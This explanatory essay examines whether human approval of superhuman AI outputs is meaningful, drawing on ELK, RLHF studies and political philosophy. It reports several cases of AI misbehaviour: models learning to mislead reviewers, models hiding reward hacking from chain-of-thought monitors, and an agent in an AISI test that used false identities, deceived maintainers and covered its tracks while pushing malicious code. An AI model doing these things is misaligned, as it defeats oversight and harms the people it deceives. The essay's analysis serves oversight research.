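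Training the AI to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" is an obvious but unreliable remedy, because the AI could learn either to report what its own model represents or to predict what a person watching the cameras would believe. Human graders score both the same whenever they can see the truth. The answers differ only when the cameras mislead, and graders then mark the false answer as correct. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a popular explanation, points out that removing every grading mistake would not solve this, because training would then give the AI no reason to prefer either way of answering.

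ARC thinks the core difficulty is learning how to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's. It ran a competition for solutions, received 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. When ARC announced the prizes in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it could describe a case that would defeat each training strategy it had thought of, though it allowed that these worst cases might never come up in practice.

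Later work has had some success when researchers know what the AI is hiding. In *Split Personality Training* (2026), researchers trained a second "honest persona" to review a model's answers for biases they had deliberately taught the model. The persona often described the trick accurately, but in many cases it argued that the trick was legitimate and approved the answer. The description could still help a human approver if she reads it and doesn't rely on the persona's verdict.

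### Experiments with human reviewers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval could make a model better at fooling people. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model usually learns to predict people's ratings, and the AI then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In the study, one small model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Another wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed two simple tests that imitated how people check code.

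Wen's team recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The team reported how often the reviewers accepted wrong outputs. Subtracting those figures from 100 percent gives the catch rates:

| Task and training signal | Catch rate before RLHF | Catch rate after RLHF |
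|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions, reward model of general preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming, simple tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and ran slightly more tests, so fatigue or laziness does not explain this result. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test a reviewer wrote. In the reading task, the trained model's invented evidence was more convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent.

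However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found serious problems in the original paper's code. In the reading task, the training software cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right, and the AI could not learn to answer correctly.

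When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. They reran only one of the two reading set-ups, and did not repeat the human study or the programming experiment, where about a third of the problems also exceeded the length limit. They accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened in products trained on users' feedback.

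The reading results are therefore weak evidence that normal RLHF makes models misleading. Wen's team defended the missing information as realistic, because reviewers often cannot check long documents. That is a weak reason to treat the experiment as a test of normal training, but people approving superhuman outputs may also have to judge an argument without being able to check what it is about. Even then, training does not always make a model deceptive. When Chandna and colleagues restored the missing-information problem but kept the newer model, the model learned little, and its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose.

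More recent experiments show the same tension between pleasing a judge and telling the truth. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, over 80 percent of a model's responses received the top rating for satisfaction, a 48 percent increase. Misleading language, including weasel words and unsupported claims, also increased. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a 2026 result by Wahi in which changing a prompt raised a score for a model's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The model had copied the expected wording but was no more precise at identifying defects.

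*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports the clearest change, in small models rewarded only for changing a simulated listener's beliefs. With a stubborn listener, one model's average effect on beliefs rose from 0.49 to 0.86. In arguments about cases from the Old Bailey, a London criminal court, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Invention was less widespread when the models trained against a neutral listener. If human approvers are like these simulated listeners, telling them to be harder to persuade could encourage more fabrication unless they can also check the claims. Few developers would reward persuasion alone, though, so these results are closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

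### Hiding the evidence of shortcuts

Approvers and AI monitors can sometimes read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that reading this reasoning could reveal far more reward hacking (shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the intended task) than watching actions and outputs alone. Adding the monitor's judgement to the training reward improved the model at first. But *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a commentary on the research, reports that with enough of this training, models learned to write reasoning that hid their intentions.

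Google reported a similar effect in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which analyses a separate training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61 percent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Dragan and Popa (2026) describe the company's approach to safety and security for Gemini 4 Argon in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

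A reviewer who counted suspicious phrases would have concluded that the model was behaving much better. If the 26 percent increase reflects the number of shortcuts, silent ones became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4/11.2). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, and nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts were still visible in the reasoning at the end. But the pressure on the reasoning is a likely cause of the drop in open discussion. Discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without access to the reasoning, which Google describes in the report passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

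A model may work out what its judges look for even when training puts no direct pressure on its reasoning. OpenAI has found that its models increasingly reason about feedback and oversight, a behavior it calls "metagaming". A model would need such reasoning to get around a check deliberately, though the reasoning is not harmful in itself.

### The AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get past a human approver who had no part in its training. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two simulated networks on which agents attempt cybersecurity challenges. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. To find out what the models could do at their best, AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

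Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the actions came from one long effort by one agent.

That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It seems to have wrongly connected the project with its task, according to the technical report material that Willison (2026) reproduces. In a volunteer project like this, the maintainers decide which proposed changes to accept. The agent researched them and pressed for approval under several invented identities, including that of an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. It also sent deceptive messages to real people. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent altered its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing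 under a new identity.

A maintainer refused the code. A member of the public had also become suspicious, opened the code in an isolated environment and warned others that it was malicious. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

The incident supports keeping sign-off. The developers' filters had been switched off, but a person still stopped an AI that was actively trying to deceive them. It also mattered that changes needed approval by default. If the project had accepted every change that nobody vetoed within a few hours, the agent would have needed only to delay or distract the maintainer.

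However, the incident contains only one such refusal, which is weak evidence about the catch rate. Even an approver who stops only 5 percent of such attempts could have stopped this one. An agent can also try again elsewhere. If each maintainer independently refused such code 90 percent of the time, an agent that approached 20 projects would have an 88 percent chance of getting it into at least one. AISI says that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", because the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier.

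People disagree about how much the incident reveals about the models. Willison, a software developer, found the attacks unsurprising given the open internet access and disabled filters. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a similar point in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, thinks people should take the behaviour extremely seriously because it has appeared in models from several developers.

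AISI had also misconfigured some of the prompts, which made the intended solution seem impossible, but agents exceeded their limits even in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. It is unclear when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. This makes little difference to a maintainer, because malicious code does the same damage whether or not the agent believes it is in a simulation.

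### Giving the approver a better chance

One reply is to give the approver evidence that the AI did not produce and cannot alter. The person who tested the malicious code had such evidence, because the code's behaviour in an isolated environment did not depend on anyone's assurances. A ministry could take its unemployment figures from a statistical office with no connection to the planning AI. But as ARC's tampered cameras show, outside evidence helps only if the AI cannot influence how people collect it, and a system that acts throughout an economy could influence a great deal. Critics that expose misleading arguments may help, but they must be independent too.

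Developers can also avoid training an AI on the decisions of the people who will approve its work. *The Most Forbidden Technique* applies this rule to any signal used to detect misbehaviour, because training on the signal teaches the AI to defeat it. Following the rule means giving up useful training. In the numerical example, the first four rounds of training on approvals raised the share of sound reports from 70 to 98 percent. As a compromise, developers could train on one group of reviewers' decisions and keep another group's out of training. The two groups would also need different review methods, because an argument that fools one careful reader will probably fool another.

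It is hard to keep approval decisions from shaping a model, even when they are left out of its training data. A company that releases whichever version wins the most approvals, or rewrites the model's prompts until approvals rise, is still selecting for what approvers like. Leaving the decisions out of training also offers little protection against an agent like the one in AISI's test, which sought approval because its task required it.

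More time helps when the approver could find the flaw, but not quickly. Wen and colleagues' reviewers had three minutes to judge answers about passages of around 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), while the people who determined the correct answers had no time limit. An organisation cannot give every output that much attention, but it can investigate a random sample of those it has approved. In the example, about 10 in every 100 approved reports are flawed after 20 rounds. An investigator who recognised half of those flaws would find about five in a sample of 100, which would be a clear warning. The approver, who stops only 1 percent of flawed reports, would be unlikely to provide it.

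Compulsory sign-off has an advantage over a time-limited veto here, because nothing takes effect while the approver investigates. She can refuse on suspicion alone. The delay does little harm to an open-source project, which can keep using its existing code, but it would harm a patient who needs treatment within the hour.

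## The case for human final authority when review is shallow

An approver who misses most of an AI system's errors may still be the one who should decide. On this view, people are entitled to have binding decisions made by someone who answers to them, even if a machine would decide better. The approver's power to refuse also keeps the arrangement revocable, because no output takes effect unless a person allows it. The low catch rate of Anthropic's testers doesn't refute either claim.

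The entitlement to human sign-off covers decisions that bind other people, such as a tax schedule or a refusal of parole, because those people cannot decline them. It does not extend to the factors of RSA-896, which bind no one.

### Expertise and the right to rule

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognising them, but he denies that this gives those people the right to rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". If a man's neighbour understands money far better than he does, he has a reason to listen to her, but she has no right to run his bank account. By the same reasoning, a superhuman AI's economic plan could be excellent advice without binding anybody.

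Estlund thinks that a power to command needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. He considers giving extra votes to educated people, and argues that somebody could reasonably object even if education improves judgement. Educated people might share biases, perhaps unidentified, whose harm outweighs the benefit of their knowledge. The same objection applies to giving a superhuman AI final authority. A citizen could reasonably suspect, without being able to prove it, that the AI's training or the company that trained it has slanted its plans. Human officials have hidden biases too, but in a democracy their power comes from a procedure that gives each adult one vote and ranks nobody's judgement above anybody else's.

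Estlund also cares about outcomes, since a coin toss would be just as fair as a democratic process that did no better than chance. On his account, an approval process that reliably did worse than chance would lose its authority, though he applies this standard to a whole political system, not to one approver. Sign-off adds more legitimacy when the signer answers to the people affected, as a minister answers to voters, or is deciding for herself, as a patient does when she consents to surgery. A contractor paid by an AI company to approve refusals of benefits does not answer to the claimants, so her signature adds little to the legitimacy of the refusals.

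Another political philosopher, Philip Pettit, has a theory of freedom that explains why revocability matters. He holds that people are unfree whenever somebody else has unchecked power over them, even if that power never harms them, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. An AI that nobody could overrule would dominate people in the same sense, even if it governed well.

The power to refuse can also improve results over many years, even if the approver cannot judge any single plan. Suppose an AI's economic plans leave a country better off by 1 unit a year for ten years, then worse off by 5 units a year. Citizens cannot understand the plans, and their government lets the first bad ones take effect. But citizens notice hospitals closing, and after two bad years the government stops approving new plans and returns to the old policy. The gains and losses cancel out. If nobody could withdraw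 the AI's power, the country would be 190 units worse off after 50 years.

However, people can keep the power to revoke a delegation without approving every output. The British Parliament must regularly renew the legislation behind the country's armed forces, but it does not approve each patrol. A city could let an AI time its traffic lights under a licence that expires every year. Renewal comes too late only for outputs that nobody can undo, such as the release of an engineered organism. So revocability is a strong reason to require sign-off for irreversible actions, but a weak one for routine actions.

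### Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision

In "A Right to a Human Decision" (*Virginia Law Review*, 2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considers four possible grounds for giving individuals this right: accuracy across the population, a person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning about individuals, and harm to third parties. He concludes that none supports a general right. He prefers a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce and which would cover due process, privacy and discrimination.

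His doubts about the value of a human decision for its own sake are understandable. An overworked official may refuse a benefit after two minutes and send a standard letter. The claimant has had no real hearing and may never learn the official's reasons. A machine could ask her for missing evidence and tell her which rule she failed to meet, and an official's signature on its decision would give her nothing more.

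Huq's alternative works best for decisions that an institution makes often and whose results it can observe. A risk score is calibrated if, for example, about 20 percent of the prisoners given a 20 percent risk of reoffending do reoffend. A parole board can check this, at least for the prisoners it releases, but a finance ministry cannot check the calibration of a ten-year plan that it adopts once. Even at the parole board, somebody has to decide what the score should predict and how much risk justifies keeping a person in prison. Huq's argument therefore weakens each prisoner's claim to human sign-off more than it weakens the public's claim to control the system. The public might exercise that control by choosing objectives democratically, without approving individual decisions.

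### Authority as a service

The strongest argument against human final authority comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, although he was writing about human governments. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he describes authority as a service to the people under it. Normally, somebody has authority over a person if she would probably act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following the authority's directives than by using her own judgement. The directives should be based on those reasons, and they replace her own weighing of them. For example, two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator gain nothing if each then reconsiders it and obeys only a ruling he agrees with.

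Raz's account of authority seems to favour a superhuman AI. On Microsoft's hardest cases, a doctor who always followed her own opinion would lose most of the benefit of the AI's greater accuracy. Raz lets a directive replace a person's own judgement to avoid this kind of loss. On his account, authority varies by person and subject, so a government's authority over drug safety might not extend to an expert pharmacologist. Likewise, an AI could have authority over a general physician but not over a specialist who outperforms it. If it outperformed every specialist, nobody would be exempt on that ground.

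But an authority has to serve the people under it. A doctor and patient usually agree about what a diagnosis is for, while students, pensioners and business owners have different reasons for wanting an economic plan, and no plan serves them all equally well. An AI trained to win approval may not serve any of these reasons.

Raz argues in a 2006 essay, *The Problem of Authority*, that people must also be able to find out whether a supposed authority deserves to be followed. Microsoft's diagnostic system has a score on cases with known answers. An AI planner has no comparable record, and success at diagnosis is little evidence of good economic judgement. So even if the planner would help people act better, they would have no good grounds for believing that it would. Raz's test therefore supports following AI most clearly where somebody can check the outputs or at least count the successes.

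The same essay adds the condition that authority is legitimate only on matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. Most people would refuse to let even an excellent matchmaker order them to marry someone. The AI's authority over a country's economic plan therefore depends on whether choosing the plan is more like choosing a spouse or diagnosing an illness. If it matters in itself that citizens govern themselves, the AI has no authority over the plan, however good the plan is. Raz would probably not have gone that far, because he valued democracy mainly for producing sound decisions. His critic Stephen Darwall also rejects the earlier step. Darwall argues that a person has a reason to follow an expert's instructions if she would do better by following them, but that this does not give the expert the standing to demand obedience.

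Raz's condition is also a problem for defenders of sign-off. If people are supposed to decide for themselves, signing a plan nobody understands is a poor way to do it.

### The dispute of November 2026

These arguments surfaced in a public quarrel between AI companies. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, published by the news site Axios, Mills (2026) cited people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic. They said some employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, if it can do so safely. As she describes it, the reasoning resembles Raz's. If AI has proved better than anyone at curing diseases or averting disasters, insisting on human control is unreasonable and may even be morally wrong. Similarly, supporters argue, people should drive much less if statistics show that self-driving cars are safer.

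Mills connected these views with past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February 2026 he said people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases," though society would need time to adapt. The same month he argued that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. In a 2024 essay he suggested one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

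Amodei replied the same day. Castro reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Society, he wrote, should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority decided more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. This is close to Estlund's position. Axios stood by its article, and The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

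Amodei mainly argued that the article had blurred the line between governing society and completing a task. Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. He accepted that companies may need to slow or stop some uses while people adapt to job losses, and that AI may need limits when it builds the next AI. 凤凰网's *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that even where AI does something better, people may want to take part so that they keep understanding and controlling what matters to them.

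Other executives had already spoken up for human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he wanted people to have agency over the future. Castro reports that Altman, at a conference in November, too called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Wang, Altman and Amodei all reject government by AI, at least in public, but Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without substantially changing the products they build.

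Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote the essay *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), adapted from a Harvard lecture, in a personal capacity. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his claim that the AI industry largely expects machines to take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He said people share this expectation because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good. Ball rejects the expectation and considers it premature, noting that unemployment is lower than people who hold it would once have predicted for systems as capable as today's.

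Employment is weak evidence of human control, however, because an approver can keep her job while the AI makes nearly all the decisions. Ball also conceded that he might be wrong. He said many basic tenets of liberalism may have to go if autonomous AI companies start to outcompete human ones.

Some critics think the public statements settle little. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's own writing that he supports a handover. Williams also cites Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community favours one. Lovely (2026) objects in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that nobody voted for the companies' attempt to replace people with machines, a complaint that applies to OpenAI and Meta as much as to Anthropic. The views Mills reports come from unnamed sources,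 so it is hard to know how many Anthropic employees hold them or how much authority they would hand over.

Amodei's distinction does reconcile some of his remarks. An AI that brakes a car is completing a task even though lives depend on it. An AI that distributes a society's resources is governing by almost any definition, and an autonomous weapon that selects whom to kill exercises one of the gravest powers a state has. Many ordinary tasks also contain decisions about other people:

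| Task | Decision inside it |
|---|---|
| Driving a car | How much risk pedestrians should bear to save a passenger time |
| Designing a cancer drug | Which side effects are acceptable in exchange for longer life |
| Writing benefits software | What counts as evidence of fraud |

Finding fraudulent unemployment claims seemed a technical task, but Michigan's MIDAS program ended up seizing people's wages. The need for human authority may therefore depend less on whether something is a task than on whether it determines what other people must put up with. Someone accountable to those people should make such choices, although she could often decide once, in advance, and let the system apply her decision, as with automatic braking in a car.

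Even a well-drawn line would not stop many small delegations from adding up to a large one. A government could approve a thousand AI systems, each for a reasonable task, and find that it no longer had any staff who could run its services without them, even though no single approval had handed over control of the government.

### Is a signature without understanding only ceremony?

A critic may say that if the approver cannot judge the plan, the AI has made the decision and her approval is only a formality. Worse, her signature may persuade the public that a person decided, and expose her to liability for something she could not have prevented.

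One reply is that nothing takes effect until the minister signs, so those who want the plan must persuade her. They may have to simplify it, try it in one region or offer a way to reverse it. But refusal is a safe default only if people can live with the status quo, and the grid operator with a single schedule can't safely refuse it.

The approver can also delay a decision to give other people time to examine it. Since 1949, Britain's House of Lords has been able to delay most bills for about a year but not block them permanently. Even if its members understand a bill no better than the government does, journalists, opponents and the people affected may use that time to find problems the Lords missed. A minister who published an AI's plan and held it for three months could get a similar benefit.

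She can also seek other advice. Even if she doesn't understand the whole plan, she can notice that two independent advisers disagree and ask each of them why. She might withhold approval until they identify the assumption they disagree about, which may be one she can judge, such as whether voters would tolerate higher food prices for five years.

A transport minister already approves bridges without checking the engineering, and few people think her approval is meaningless. In Britain, a department's most senior civil servant must ask the minister for a written instruction before carrying out spending that fails certain tests, such as value for money. The minister may give it, and it is normally published. She may know less about the project than her officials, but everyone can see that she made the decision and can challenge her over it.

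The comparison fails in several ways when the expert is a superhuman AI. The minister's engineers learned their profession from people she did not appoint, and other engineers of equal skill can inspect their work. She can replace them without losing the ability to build bridges. She also has some idea of what might bias them, such as money, ambition or loyalty to a former employer. She has much less basis for trusting an AI whose work no human expert can assess.

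She may not gain much by consulting more AI systems, either. Suppose five engineers each miss a fatal flaw 20 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. Five copies of one AI model with the same miss rate may share the same blind spot, and then all five would miss the flaw one time in five. Real engineers are not fully independent, because they read the same textbooks, but copies of one model are likely to be much less independent.

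A power to refuse can also be lost through disuse. No British monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708, and a refusal today would cause a constitutional crisis. The legal power survives, but nobody can rely on it as a check. A minister could end up in a similar position if she has signed every plan for ten years and her ministry has built all its budgets around them. To prevent this, the ministry could keep its own planners and occasionally run a programme without the AI, so that it still knows how to refuse. If the minister has a tolerable alternative, time and independent advice, her signature is more than ceremony even when her review is shallow, but the critic is right that it is only ceremony if she has none of these.

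### Limiting the gap

Another way to answer the critic is to stop AI from advancing beyond what people can understand. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. Elections and ministers could still exist then, but voters would have little idea what to hold the ministers accountable for.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, signed on 30 November 2026, proposes that AI companies agree to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It warns that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

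Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarises the two principles. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each capability threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

Monitorability is a sensible place to start, because people who cannot tell what a system is doing will struggle to know when to stop it. But it does not guarantee that they can evaluate the system's work. An overseer might follow every step an AI took in writing an economic plan, confirm that it broke no rules, and still not know whether the plan was good. The limit would therefore do more to protect people's power to refuse than to ensure that their approval was informed. A company would also have to test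 monitorability carefully, since OpenAI and Google have both found that training pressure on a model's written reasoning can teach the model to hide misbehaviour rather than stop misbehaving.

#### Measuring with perplexity

To track progress, OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂, …, p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then:

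perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N]

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would mean a limit on how low perplexity could go. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), defends the measure by arguing that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one process, training a system to predict a very large body of data. A score for prediction should then track that intelligence.

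Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) welcomes the published scores but cautions that they are hard to compare between companies, partly because models divide text differently. If two models give the same passage a total probability of 1 in 2³⁰, the one that splits it into 10 tokens has a perplexity of 8 and the one that splits it into 15 has a perplexity of 4, although they predicted the passage equally well. Researchers can correct for this by measuring per character instead of per token, but differences in training data are harder to remove.

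The other problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's own scores differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because most of the progress between them came from later training and from models that reason before answering. A limit just below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

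Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this loophole from 19 models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. On an index that combines many capability tests, models with the same perplexity improved by 6.9 points a year, while the best downloadable models overall improved by 13.3. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress, though the estimate is uncertain and between 35 and 75 percent of the pace could remain. Companies would also put more effort into improvements the cap didn't restrict. They might game the measure too, since, as Ivanov points out, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

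Even a perfect version of this measure would not tell an approver how large the capability gap is, because perplexity describes only the model, and the gap also depends on the task and the person. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A finance ministry could not tell from a model's perplexity whether its economists would be able to follow the model's plan. The measure is more useful as a warning that a large jump in ability may be coming. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calls it a natural metric for setting limits.

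#### Who would enforce a limit?

Constantin observes that the proposal sets no initial limit, names nobody to check that companies comply, and includes no penalty if they don't. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary under the same title, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, since OpenAI presents its post as a starting point, and a limit can change over time and still bind, as speed limits do. But drivers don't set their own speed limits, and if the companies decide when their safeguards are good enough to loosen the rule, it will do little to restrain them.

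In *Keep the Future Human*, published in March 2025, Anthony Aguirre proposes something firmer. He wants governments to prevent the development of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He thinks people could not meaningfully control such systems, and that many of the dangers would remain even if they reliably did what people wanted. Governments would require companies to account for the computation they use, and would cap it for both training and running a model. Only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, so governments could enforce the caps through the supply chain and through security features in the chips. Humanity could later decide to build more powerful systems, but only deliberately and after learning how to do so safely.

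Unlike OpenAI's plan, Aguirre's specifies a quantity to cap, computation, and an enforcer. But a fixed cap would become less effective over time because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation. If efficiency tripled every year, after three years a company could do within the cap what would have needed 27 times as much computation at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase prefers perplexity to computation as the measure.

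Competition threatens both plans. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, "at a real competitive cost". On the day OpenAI published its proposal, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. These cases suggest that a leading company can delay its work briefly on its own. A limit lasting years would be much harder to keep without rules that also bound its rivals, including those in other countries. Aguirre accepts that this would eventually take international agreements.

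AI already outperforms people in some fields, and a limit on future models would not close those gaps. Aguirre would allow tools that are superhuman but narrow, or that do not act on their own. His limit could therefore permit a system that only wrote economic plans for a minister to approve, and she would still be unable to tell a good plan from a bad one. Such outputs would require a rule about which uses are allowed, as well as a limit on building powerful AI.

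OpenAI's limits are relative to people, so if approvers lose skills as they rely on AI, the gap between people and models could widen even if no company released a better model. If growing human ability is a reason to loosen the limits, shrinking ability should be a reason to tighten them, and companies would have to withdraw models that people had come to depend on.

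## Responsibility and the law's demand for a human reviewer

When a decision causes harm, people want to know who made it. A signature names the person who approved it and records what she approved and when, which an investigator can compare with the evidence she had. Because she knows this, she has a reason to check before she signs.

The strength of that reason depends on what checking can achieve. Suppose that a share b of outputs is bad, and that careful reading raises an approver's catch rate from h₀ to h₁. If approving a bad output would cost her D, in fines, lost work or reputation, and careful reading costs her c in time, she gains by reading carefully when

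b(h₁ − h₀)D > c

Suppose 1 output in 100 is bad and a careful reading takes €50 of a reviewer's time. If reading carefully raises her catch rate from 10 to 70 percent, a penalty of about €8,300 for approving a bad output makes it worthwhile. If the output is mostly too difficult for her to assess and careful reading only raises the rate to 12 percent, the penalty has to reach €250,000. If careful reading makes no difference, no penalty will make her do it. A large one would only lead her to refuse more outputs, demand more pay or leave the job to somebody with less to lose.

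### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners have faced a similar problem with autonomous weapons. Many want these weapons to stay under "meaningful human control", because a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) develops the phrase into a philosophical theory with two necessary conditions.

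They call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and would have to behave differently if those reasons or the relevant facts were different. Their example of a failure is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow. It did well on its test pictures, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The reasons need not be the operator's, since a self-driving car can track a legislature's traffic rules. They need not be good reasons either. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is guilty because she has meaningful control over the weapon.

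The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and how it might affect the world, and to understand that others may justifiably hold her responsible. The same person has to meet both parts. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but think only the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, nobody meets the condition.

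A superhuman output can pass this test, because the condition is that someone understands the system, not every output. A hospital director can know that a diagnostic AI is right in about 83 percent of very hard cases, and how a wrong diagnosis affects patients, without following its reasoning in any one case. But nobody has comparable knowledge of an AI that writes ten-year economic plans. Even its developers may not know how it fails, and having a minister sign the plan does not give anyone that knowledge.

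A defender of sign-off could reply that responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver who can't control the car when it crashes is still responsible, because he chose to drink. Similarly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. A minister who knowingly signs a plan she can't judge is therefore answerable for gambling on the system, but not for missing a flaw she had no way of finding. The decision to put the system into use then matters most, and signing each later plan adds little. Knowing that she can't judge the plan also falls short of the understanding that the tracing condition demands, so on a strict reading the economic plan is outside meaningful human control whoever signs it.

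### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act, the most extensive law on the subject, also looks for control in the whole arrangement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the current text, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
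- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

This list does not include approving each output. A person on the loop can meet these requirements, because the system may act by default as long as she can stop or reverse it. The Act covers both software that ranks job applicants and safety components in lifts, and a component that must stop a falling lift cannot wait for approval. Article 14 therefore requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

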